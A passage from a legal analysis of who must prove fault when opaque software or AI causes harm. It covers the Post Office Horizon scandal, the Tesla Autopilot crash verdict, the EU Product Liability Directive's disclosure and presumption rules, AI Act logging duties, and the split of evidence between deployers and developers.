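*Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the website Post Office Scandal, notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case involving a sub-postmaster. New Law Journal reports that the Ministry of Justice attributes the injustice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2021 when it quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise.

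Section 69 might not have saved them either. It was not very demanding, since the House of Lords had allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills in 1993, and a Fujitsu engineer would probably have been willing to say that Horizon worked. The failure to disclose the records seems the larger cause. But the presumption made that failure easier, because a prosecutor who does not have to show that a system is reliable has little reason to look for its faults.

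#### Attempts at reform

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on changing the presumption. The ministry suggested distinguishing ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence specifically generated by software. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics, proposed three tiers that would separate machine-learning systems from simple devices, with the prosecution required to show reliability.

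Governments had resisted reform for years on practical grounds. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records her quoting ministers from successive governments, who warned that almost every criminal case relies on some computer evidence and that a change could delay the courts. That concern is reasonable for undisputed text messages and payment records, but weaker when the software's output is the main evidence that a crime took place.

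In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. A milder amendment in March would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and required a court to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. In the March debate, which Parallel Parliament also records, Lord Arbuthnot said that France, Germany and India all place stricter conditions on such evidence and their criminal courts still function. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on the understanding that the government would act through the rules of criminal procedure.

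The presumption is still in force. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, from the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, amended those rules in June 2026 but left the ones on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. Keir Starmer's government, which had invited the views, left office the same year.

Reforming only the criminal rules would also leave a gap, because the presumption applies in civil cases as well. A city could rely on it if a cleaning robot's log recorded that the robot had braked in time and the family said the log was wrong. Arbuthnot asked the minister to address the civil rules too. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could challenge a faulty record without proper access to the system that produced it, and also expressed worry about AI systems that present false information as fact.

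### Tesla's crash data

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer within a lane and adjust speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

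Autopilot used neural networks to interpret images from its cameras. The best evidence of what it had detected was a package of data that the car recorded around the time of the crash. The car sent this package to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. A Tesla technician told the police that the data on the car's Autopilot computer was corrupted, and Tesla later told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the package.

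The plaintiffs then had an outside specialist, a hacker who works under a pseudonym, examine a copy of the computer's memory. The deleted file was still there, along with signs that the car had uploaded it. After that, Tesla found the file on its own servers. The plaintiffs accused the company of concealment, while Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not meant to hide anything.

If the memory had been overwritten and Tesla had never found its copy, Rule 37(e) on lost data would have allowed an adverse inference only if the plaintiffs proved intent. That is hard to do when a company's explanation is that it searched badly. The plaintiffs avoided this problem because the car happened to retain a deleted file and they could pay an expert to recover it.

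The plaintiffs' case concerned choices that people at Tesla had made, so they did not need the data to show why the neural networks produced any particular output. They argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee, who was overriding the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator.

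In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to set the verdict aside, partly because the jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" the verdict.

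Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and several organisations filed briefs supporting it in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, since the jury held the driver mainly responsible. A business coalition objects to a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation. The appeal was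 still pending in August 2026.

### Access to the evidence and the risk of error

| | Toyota | Horizon | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of software | Conventional | Conventional | Neural networks for vision, with conventional code around them |
| Who held the evidence | Toyota, which had to let experts read the code | The Post Office and Fujitsu | Tesla, though a deleted copy survived in the car |
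| Which way the rule leaned | Towards the injured person, who could prove a defect without naming the bug | Towards the Post Office, because courts presumed that the computer worked | Towards Tesla, because the plaintiffs had to prove their case without a presumption |
| Main risk of error | Making Toyota pay for a driver's mistake | Convicting innocent people, which happened in hundreds of cases | Rejecting a valid claim for lack of data |

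The comparison is uneven, because most of the Horizon cases were criminal and the other two disputes were about money. A wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award of damages, and a prosecutor is supposed to remove any reasonable doubt, so Horizon does not prove that a civil presumption against companies would be right. But it shows that a rebuttable presumption can be nearly impossible to rebut for someone without access to the system. Toyota faced only an inference, and it had its own code, engineers and test results to answer it with.

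Nobody can say how often the rule in the Toyota cases led to the wrong result. A NASA study in 2011 found no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that drivers had reported, although Beasley Allen says Toyota withheld some of the code from NASA. The jury in Bookout's case may have been right about the software or may have made Toyota pay for a driver's error.

Horizon's errors became known because engineers had recorded intelligible bugs and a court eventually made the Post Office produce the records. With a neural network, the same kind of records might show what the system did without settling whether it was faulty. A mistaken presumption could then stand indefinitely, whether it favoured a company with a defective system or counted against one with a sound system.

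## The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on liability without fault. It expressly covers software and includes presumptions about defective products. It applies mainly to the manufacturer, which for an AI system is normally the developer. A deployer such as the city counts as a manufacturer only in special cases, for instance if it substantially modifies the robot. Negligence claims against the city stay under national law because the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal that would have eased the burden of proof in such claims.

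Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The claimant can then get help in stages:

1. If the claimant makes the claim plausible, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence.
2. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
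3. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.
4. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

No court has applied these rules yet, because they cover only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Much of the guidance on their meaning comes from the recitals, or explanatory opening paragraphs, of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text sent to lawmakers for adoption. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but recitals cannot override the articles.

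### Disclosure of evidence

Suppose the stroller accident happens in Germany and the family sues the robot's maker. Under Article 9, the family can ask for disclosure once it presents facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The German government's bill to implement the Directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), explains that claimants will usually meet this test if they set out every element of the claim coherently and concrete signs give it some probability. A video of the robot hitting a parked stroller and a doctor's report on the baby should be enough, and the family does not have to identify a flaw in the software.

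The maker must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, an expert would need the technical documentation, plus logs of the inputs, outputs and internal states of the robot's subsystems for the few minutes before and after the accident. Under Recital 42, the duty includes creating documents by compiling or classifying evidence the maker already has. The family could therefore ask for a table of every object this robot detected but discarded since the supplier raised the threshold. A request for new tests with patterned strollers would probably go too far, because the results do not exist yet.

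The court can also order the maker to present the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. Such an order prevents a company from complying by delivering a hard drive of unlabelled sensor readings. However, a court cannot order an explanation that no engineer can give, so disclosure addresses secrecy but not intrinsic opacity.

Disclosure has other limits. It covers only the defendant's evidence, and recital 43 leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. If the city's contractor has the logs and the family has sued only the maker, the family cannot use Article 9 to get them. The German bill also requires a pending lawsuit, so the family has to pay to start a case before it can see the evidence it needs to decide whether the case is worth starting. Recital 42 also protects communications covered by legal professional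 privilege. A European company might therefore be able to keep unfavourable tests out of a case by having its lawyers commission them, as Workday did in California.

The maker can request evidence from the family too. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that an unattended stroller with its brake off could have rolled suddenly towards the robot. The maker could ask to examine the brake and any photographs the guardian took.

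### Trade secrets in court

Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. They must also be able to protect trade secrets, and under recital 45 the available measures must at least include restricting who can read a document or attend a hearing, and releasing only redacted documents or transcripts. Under the German bill, a judge can classify information as confidential if it might be a trade secret, without first deciding whether it is one. Anyone who learns the information through the case may not use or reveal it elsewhere, even after the case ends. The judge can restrict access to a small number of reliable people, but these must include at least one individual from each side and that side's lawyers.

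German business considers the protection of trade secrets inadequate. In the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026), the transcript of an April 2026 hearing, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that a competitor could secretly fund a group claim to obtain a robotics start-up's source code. A court can fine someone who misuses a secret up to €100,000 or detain them for up to a year, but the fine will not deter a competitor if the secret is worth millions. Kulaga wanted the law to prevent leaks as well as punish them.

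The concern about hidden funders is reasonable, but the bill is not as purely punitive as Kulaga suggested, because a judge can exclude the funder by letting only a few individuals see the secret. The remaining risk is that one of them passes it on.

Kulaga also predicted an immense administrative burden, but the government estimates in its bill that disclosure will cost all companies together about €26,000 a year. The government must expect very few disclosure orders, since a single review of source code like the one in the Toyota litigation would probably cost more than that.

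### When the court presumes a defect

If the maker fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The German bill applies the presumption when the maker disobeys a court order. The family does not have to prove a bad motive, so the rule is harder on defendants than the US federal rule on lost data. Recital 46 justifies the presumption as an incentive to disclose, so it does not depend on a guess about what the withheld files contain.

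The presumption does not clearly apply to evidence that the maker no longer has. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a maker that carelessly overwrote its camera images months before the lawsuit has no images left to disclose. The family would then have to rely on national rules, such as the German doctrine on obstruction of proof.

The court also presumes a defect when a product obviously malfunctions during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A robot driving into a parked stroller is less clearly an obvious malfunction, because the maker could blame vandals' stickers, as it could under the American malfunction doctrine. The maker could also reply that the software discarded detections with low scores, as its engineers had designed it to do. The recital justifies the presumption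 on the ground that the existence of a defect is undisputed in such circumstances, but a maker with a plausible alternative explanation will dispute it.

Even if the court presumes a defect, the claimant must still establish that it caused the damage. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes causation if it is established that the product is defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under Recital 47, courts should judge what is typical mainly from similar cases. A collision is certainly typical of a robot that cannot detect strollers. But if the court presumed the defect because the maker withheld its files, the defect remains unidentified, and it is difficult to determine what damage would be typical of it. A sensible court might assume a defect in whatever the withheld files concerned, but the Directive contains no such rule. A maker could also argue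 that a defect has not been "established" if the court has only presumed it.

### Missing logs and the postponed AI Act duties

The remaining ground for presuming a defect is a breach of a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Under recital 46, this includes failing to equip a product to log information about its operation when EU or national law requires it. This is the closest the Directive comes to the Expert Group's 2019 proposal on missing logs, but it is narrower because the court presumes only a defect, not causation.

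The recital also covers only products that were never able to keep a log. If the maker installed a recorder and the contractor later deleted the files, the robot complied with the requirement and the presumption does not apply. A maker could also rely on the wording of the article and argue that a logging duty does not protect against the risk of a collision, because a log does not prevent one. The recital plainly supports the opposite reading, and a court will probably follow it.

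The EU's AI Act is the most important law on logging for AI. It requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and to keep the logs under the developer's control for at least six months. The duties for the first group of high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, four months before the new liability rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate, so it would probably apply to a cleaning robot, if the robot counts as high-risk.

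For nearly 20 months, therefore, a maker could sell such a robot without a recorder and not breach the AI Act. If the stroller accident happened in 2027, the family could use the presumption only if some other safety law required a log. The effect may outlast the delay, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A robot sold in early 2028 could still be cleaning streets in 2033 without the Act requiring it to keep a log.

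The family could still argue that people are entitled to expect a recorder on an autonomous machine, and a court could agree, since it may consider all the circumstances when it decides whether a product is defective. But the family would have to persuade the court, and the presumption was supposed to spare them that kind of work.

### When proof is excessively difficult

Article 10(4) is the provision that deals most directly with intrinsic opacity. It applies when the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, despite the disclosure of evidence. If the claimant then shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume it.

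The difficulty is fairly easy to establish. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of a complex technology. Its example of a complex causal link is one that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants must argue that the difficulty exists, but they do not have to prove it. They also need not explain the AI system's specific characteristics or how those characteristics make causation harder to establish. Without that rule, a family might have had to pay an expert to show why the accident could not be explained. The maker can still dispute the difficulty, for example by using its logs to show what caused the accident.

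Opacity therefore lets the claimant use an easier test, but it does not count as evidence that the product was defective. That seems right, since models without defects can be just as opaque.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe how an expert with good logs could help the family show that a defect was likely. The expert might find that the stroller was missing from the robot's list of detected objects, and that the raw sensor data looked normal, which would make jamming unlikely. The expert could then infer that the robot kept moving because it had not detected the stroller, but could not say why it had not. The maker might also show that the same robot would have stopped in slightly different light. The family would struggle to meet an ordinary high standard of proof with this evidence, but under Article 10(4) it should be enough to show that the missed detection likely caused the collision.

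Whether the missed detection is a defect is a harder question, and only partly a factual one. A court might know exactly how often the robot misses strollers and still have to decide what miss rate makes it defective. Article 10(4) can fill a gap in the facts, but it does not set the level of safety the court should require.

Some of the Directive's other provisions help with that. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider its failure to do so, which matters if the family also sues the supplier of an obstacle-detection system. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Recital 30 also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every robot with the same software version runs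 the same model, so one successful claim might help everyone whom that version later injures.

The directive also protects the maker. Suppose the supplier later released an update that combined camera images with distance measurements, so that the robot could detect the stroller as a solid object. Under Article 7, the court could not find the old version defective solely because a better one appeared. Without this rule, companies would have a reason to delay safety improvements.

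#### Adding up the possible causes

In the stroller accident, each possible cause had a probability below one half under the invented figures used earlier. The Directive helps the family because the maker of the finished robot is also liable for defective components it built in, and because its liability is not reduced when a third party contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security weakness in the product (Recital 55).

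If the court regarded both the raised threshold (35%) and the weakness to stickers (20%) as defects, it could add the two figures to get a 55% probability that a defect caused the collision. Article 10(4) does not appear to require the family to choose between them. Under recital 51, the maker is not liable for the missed update if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it, though it may still be liable for the flaw that the update was meant to fix.

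### Does "likely" make a difference?

The effect of Article 10(4) depends on the standard of proof a national court would otherwise apply. According to the German bill, a claimant under the new rule needs to prove only probability instead of giving full proof. A family whose claim is 60% likely to be true would normally fail to convince a German judge, but would now win unless the maker rebutted the claim.

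In Ireland, a civil claimant wins by showing that a fact is more likely than not. If "likely" in Article 10(4) means the same thing, an Irish family that satisfies the article has already proved its case in the ordinary way, and the rule adds almost nothing. It would help only if "likely" could mean something less, such as a 40% probability.

Both sides have respectable arguments. EU lawmakers explain in recital 48 that the usual standard of proof often calls for a high degree of probability, which suggests that they were thinking of countries like Germany and wanted to lower the standard there to roughly Ireland's. On the other hand, under the same recital the defect need only be "a likely cause" of the damage, and two causes with a 40% chance each might both fit that description. A court may also be reluctant to read the rule in a way that changes nothing in member states whose standard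 is already that low.

Another article gives a small clue to the meaning of "likely". A manufacturer can escape liability if it is "probable" that the defect did not exist when the product went on the market. The English text uses "likely" for what the claimant must show, but the German bill uses *wahrscheinlich* for both. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so this supports reading "likely" as "probable", which most lawyers would take to mean more than one half. That is probably the better reading, but the Court of Justice will have to settle the matter. Until it does, the same evidence may satisfy a judge in one country and not in another.

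### Relief without a reversal

Recital 48 states the aim of helping claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". This is accurate about where the burden starts. If a judge has heard all the evidence and still has no idea whether the robot was defective, the family would lose under Article 10(4) because it has not shown that a defect was likely, whereas the maker would lose under a full reversal.

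Once the family has shown this, the maker has the right to rebut, but the Directive does not specify how convincing the rebuttal must be. Under German procedural law, a party normally rebuts a legal presumption by proving the opposite. Suppose the family's evidence puts the probability of a defect at 60%, and the maker's test results bring it down to 45%. If the court treats Article 10(4) as a true presumption, the family wins, because 45% is still far too high for the maker to have proved that there was no defect. If the rule merely lowers the standard of proof, the maker wins, because a defect is no longer likely.

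The German government describes its version of Article 10(4) as a rule about the standard of proof and not, technically, as a legal presumption. But its bill refers to the ordinary rule on rebutting presumptions when it discusses the maker's right to respond, and the Directive calls Article 10(4) a presumption. A German court could therefore treat the rule either way, and the choice could easily decide a case about a model that nobody can interpret.

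Rupert Bellinghausen, who has defended companies in product liability cases for 30 years, spoke for the German Bar Association's civil law committee at the Bundestag hearing. Bellinghausen supported making claims about AI easier to prove, because a consumer cannot look inside the system, but criticised the number of presumptions. If an artificial hip fails in a patient who runs marathons, for example, the manufacturer may find it very difficult to prove that the running was to blame. Companies might then settle weak claims before a court had examined the facts, as Bellinghausen thinks happens in the United States.

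Even a lawyer who acts only for companies accepted the case for easier proof in the field where opacity is greatest. The warning about settlements is plausible, although Article 10(4) still requires claimants to show that a defect or causal link is likely before the presumption helps them. The risk is greater with disclosure, because the plausibility test is easy to meet and a company may pay to avoid opening its files.

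### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Even if the court finds or presumes a defect, the maker has several defences, which it must prove. The most relevant to opaque systems is the development risk defence, under which the maker is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the maker itself knew.

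A flaw inside an uninterpretable model can be discovered even if no one can explain it, though a maker might argue otherwise. A tester who knew nothing about the model's parameters could have placed patterned strollers in front of patterned banners and discovered that the robot sometimes missed them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also note that researchers already knew in 2019 that vision systems can fail when objects appear in new lighting, from new angles or against new backgrounds. That knowledge makes the defence look weak in the stroller case. The defence would be stronger if the failure depended on a combination of conditions so strange that no reasonable programme of tests would have included it. But the legal test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, which is more demanding than whether a careful company would have.

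The defence also covers only weaknesses that nobody could have discovered while the maker controlled the robot, and the maker keeps control for as long as it can update the robot. If researchers published the weakness two years after the sale, the maker could not rely on what people knew at the time of sale.

Software makers mostly lose another traditional defence, that the product was sound when it left the factory. They cannot use it if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause was within their control. In the stroller case, the supplier raised the threshold through an update. If the maker allowed that update, it cannot avoid liability by proving that the robot detected strollers perfectly on the day of sale.

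Member states may abolish the development risk defence in some circumstances. They can keep existing national exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exceptions must be proportionate, serve the public interest and apply only to specific kinds of product. The German bill generally keeps the defence but removes it for certain genetically modified products. A country could in principle do the same for some kinds of AI. The maker would then be liable for an undiscoverable flaw in that country, but not in one that kept the defence.

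### Harms the Directive leaves out

The Directive compensates people for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Companies cannot claim, and individuals cannot claim for property they use only for work or data they use professionally. The baby's injury and the stroller both qualify. The Directive also removes the old exclusion of the first €500 of property damage, as the Austrian software maker Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*. That exclusion might have covered the entire price of the stroller.

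Under recital 24, pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Someone wrongly refused a loan or a job because of a model's output therefore cannot use any of the presumptions described above. European job applicants are still covered by separate discrimination rules, but someone who only loses money because of an opaque system has to rely on contract or national law. The exclusion depends on the type of harm, not the type of error, so if a diagnostic system missed cancers more often in one ethnic group, an injured patient could still claim for the physical injury.

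The Directive concentrates on physical accidents and on the companies that make products. It therefore leaves out many of the decisions that people worry about most when they discuss opaque AI, and it is a poor test of a general rule for deployers.

### Start date and national laws

The new rules cover a product only if it first went on sale or into use on or after 9 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, the text said "after 9 December". Because the old rules covered products from before 9 December, a product launched on that day would have fallen under neither set of rules.

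Which rules apply depends on when the robot reached the market, not on when the accident happened. If the city bought its robots in 2025, the old rules would govern a collision in 2030, without the new disclosure duty or the presumptions. Since product liability claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, both sets of rules will remain in use until late 2036. An update, though not a minor bug fix, might bring an old robot under the new rules, because recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as newly put on the market at the time of the change. The family would have to show that raising the detection threshold increased the danger and changed the robot's performance in a way that the maker's original risk assessment had not foreseen.

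Directives generally take effect through national legislation, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to put theirs in place for this one. The German parliament, the Bundestag, passed its law on 8 October, the date Hausding (2026) had given for the vote in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the law was published on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports. It is Germany's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989.

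Austria is running late in transposing the Directive. Its justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on 23 October, and the consultation closed on 12 November. By 4 December, five days before the deadline, the government had not introduced a bill. Januschewsky advises Austrian software companies to act as though the new law already applied, because the Directive leaves the legislature little room to change the rules.

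That is sensible advice for companies, but it would not fully protect an Austrian family. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, judges can interpret the existing rules in line with the Directive only as far as the wording allows, and they may struggle to read a new presumption into a 1988 statute. The family might be able to claim compensation from Austria for the delay. Otherwise, its best hope is that parliament backdates the law to 9 December. The ministry's draft would allow this because it covers all products that reach the market after 8 December.

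## Whether the deployer or the developer should bear the burden

The Product Liability Directive's presumptions rarely apply to deployers, so they would not help the family against a contractor that neglected the robot's updates or gave one supervisor too many robots to watch. A new rule could fill this gap by putting the burden of proof on the deployer. But a common reason for shifting the burden is that the other side controls the evidence, and control of the evidence about an AI system is usually divided.

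### Who holds which evidence

The developer has the model's weights, training data and test results. The deployer has the inputs, the operating logs, its instructions to staff and the records of its decision to use the system.

| Disputed fact | Who normally holds the evidence | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone tested the model on cases like this one | Developer | Test results and training data |
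| Whether an update changed the model's behaviour | Developer | The parameters of both versions and notes on the change |
| What the system received and what it returned | Deployer, unless the developer runs the system | Inputs and operating logs |
| Whether staff had the time and authority to overrule the system | Deployer | Instructions, training records and work schedules |
| Whether the system suited the job | Both | The developer's account of its limits and the deployer's reasons for choosing it |

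A rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever controls the evidence would therefore put it on different parties for different facts. In the stroller accident, the vision supplier should have to show whether it tested the raised threshold on strollers, and the contractor should have to show how many robots its supervisor was watching. If a court made the contractor prove that the threshold was sound, it would only shift the family's difficulty in proving their case to a company that knows little more about the threshold than they do.

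EU law already draws a similar line in the AI Act's right to an explanation. People seriously affected by certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer what part the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The European Commission's *Commission services considerations on possible substantive amendments* (2024) explains that this right does not cover how the system processed its inputs. The deployer only has to explain its own decision-making, which it should be able to do.

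Dividing the burden by fact disadvantages claimants. The family may not know which company holds which information, and may have to sue both to find out. Each company might then prove that it took reasonable care with its own part, and the family would lose even though the two parts had worked badly together. That can happen in any system based on fault, but is more likely when two organisations share the work.

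### A hospital that rents its model

The division is hardest to apply when the deployer never possesses the model. Suppose an emergency department sends its head scans to a vendor's online service, which reports whether each scan shows a bleed. The service misses one patient's bleed, a doctor accepts the result, and the patient suffers brain damage.

The hospital can produce the scan, the model's answer and the time. It may not know which version of the model gave the answer, because the vendor can replace the model without the hospital noticing. The vendor has the model and probably the detailed logs, but it does not know how many scans the doctor had to read that night or whether the hospital had told staff to trust negative results.

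The vendor may depend on another company's general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, that company must document the model's training and testing, and must give information to developers, such as the vendor, who build the model into their own systems. Neither the hospital nor the patient is entitled to that information merely because the hospital uses the finished service.

#### Errors that a user cannot foresee

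*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) explains why a claim against the hospital could fail even if the claimant had all the records. Many AI tools are useful because they find patterns people cannot see. A doctor who disagrees with such a tool often cannot tell whether it is wrong or has detected something the doctor missed. Negligence law does not hold people liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented, so Selbst fears that errors will stop being the operator's fault and become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology". AI might reduce injuries overall while leaving the people it does injure without compensation.

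If Selbst is right, reversing the burden of proof would help the patient less than it seems to. The hospital could call a few experienced doctors to testify that nobody would have questioned the result, and would win despite bearing the burden.

However, a hospital can predict roughly how many errors a model will make in a year even if it can't foresee which patients they will affect. Suppose the hospital scans 400 patients with brain bleeds each year and the model misses 5% of them. The hospital can expect about 20 misses and decide whether to pay for a second reader who would catch half of them. It makes sense to ask the hospital to justify that decision, because the hospital made it and should have the figures it relied on.

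Selbst also points out that people have limited attention and judgment when they work with machines. A doctor who has seen the tool give 500 correct answers may not examine the next one closely. The hospital again holds the evidence about that risk, such as how often staff overrule the tool.

Selbst objects to pursuing only the vendor and not the hospital, because professionals could then escape their duty of care by buying "a fancier computer". That is a good reason to keep deployers liable for their own conduct, but it does not follow that they should be liable for what the model does. Selbst thinks negligence law will probably need help from legislation that requires AI systems to be interpretable and transparent.

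Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies equally to vendors and hospitals. It preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a hospital could still argue that no careful hospital would have foreseen the error.

### When a deployer counts as the manufacturer

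The EU's product liability rules treat software as a product even if customers only access it online, so the vendor is a manufacturer. A hospital that only uses the vendor's service is not a manufacturer, but it can become one in three ways.

**Using its own brand.** An organisation that puts its name or trademark on a product, and so presents itself as the manufacturer, is liable as one. If the hospital offers patients a symptom checker under its own name, it is liable for defects in the checker even if a vendor wrote all the code. This liability rests on patients' reliance on the hospital's name, not on who controls the evidence. Patients may have had no way of knowing that another company was involved.

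A hospital whose engineers train their own model to read scans is the model's manufacturer, even if it never sells the model. The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2001 under the old directive. A Danish hospital had ruined a donor kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid made in a hospital dispensary. The Court held that using the fluid in treatment was enough to put it into circulation, and that public funding of the operation made no difference. A hospital that trains its own model is both liable for it and in possession of the evidence, because it has the model, the tests and the logs.

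An organisation that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it into use or on the market, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. Retraining a purchased model on a hospital's own scans might count as a substantial modification, under the same test as an update to the robot, if it created dangers that the vendor had not foreseen in the original risk assessment. If the vendor supplies a retraining tool for this purpose, it has probably foreseen the change, and the hospital is probably not a manufacturer.

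Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. For example, a company that adds a roof rack to a van could show that the rack did not affect the van's faulty brakes. This defence is harder to use for a neural network because retraining can slightly alter every parameter, so a hospital that retrains one might not be able to identify any unaffected part.

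Under comparable rules in the AI Act, a deployer takes over the developer's regulatory duties if, for example, it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that used an ordinary chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first would probably meet this condition, and would then owe a developer's duties for a system it did not design.

### The deployer's duty to keep logs

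Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other law, most likely data protection law, can change it. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

The deployer has to keep logs but not create them. The developer decides what the system records, so a hospital that stores every log may still have no record of the model's version. If the logs stay on the vendor's servers, the hospital may not control them, and the vendor then has its own duty to keep them for six months.

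Six months is long enough for the stroller accident, since the family knew about the collision at once, but it is short for a missed tumour that another doctor finds two years later. Hospitals often have to keep medical records for much longer, but a court might not count a vendor's technical logs as medical records.

The duty will also probably not apply to diagnostic software until the postponed date of 2 August 2028, because such software is usually a medical device. Until then, a patient who complains about missing logs would have to rely on another duty to keep them, such as one in national medical law.

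### The proposed AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including those against deployers. It covered any type of damage or victim, so a company or a rejected job applicant could have used it if national law allowed the underlying claim.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) stops short of fully reversing the burden of proof. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool, fearing that a reversal would expose companies to higher liability risks and hamper innovation. Its consultation drew 233 responses. Consumer organisations, academic institutions and members of the public strongly supported easing the burden, and supported strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate, and businesses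 warned against shifting the burden completely, although many smaller ones favoured easing it.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) is a version updated after lawmakers agreed on the AI Act. The articles that matter most are Article 3, on disclosure, and Article 4, on causation.

#### Disclosure

Article 3 would have let a court order a developer or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. An injured person could have asked for an order before suing if the company had refused a request and there was enough evidence to make a claim plausible. Once a claim was under way, the court could have ordered a company to preserve evidence. Disclosure would have had to be necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.

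The proposed AI Liability Directive would have worked better than the current rules when evidence is split between the deployer and the developer. A patient who had sued only the hospital could have asked for the vendor's test results, after first making all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the hospital. The Product Liability Directive provides for disclosure only of evidence that the defendant has.

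If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. But the presumption would have applied only to defendants. If the vendor refused and the patient had not sued it, the court could not have presumed anything against the hospital, which had not disobeyed the order. To benefit from the presumption, the patient would have had to sue the vendor as well.

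#### The link between the fault and the output

A claim about an AI system often has two causal links. The defendant's fault must have affected the system's output, and the output must have caused the injury. Opacity mainly affects the link between the fault and the output, and Article 4 would have presumed that link if three conditions were met:

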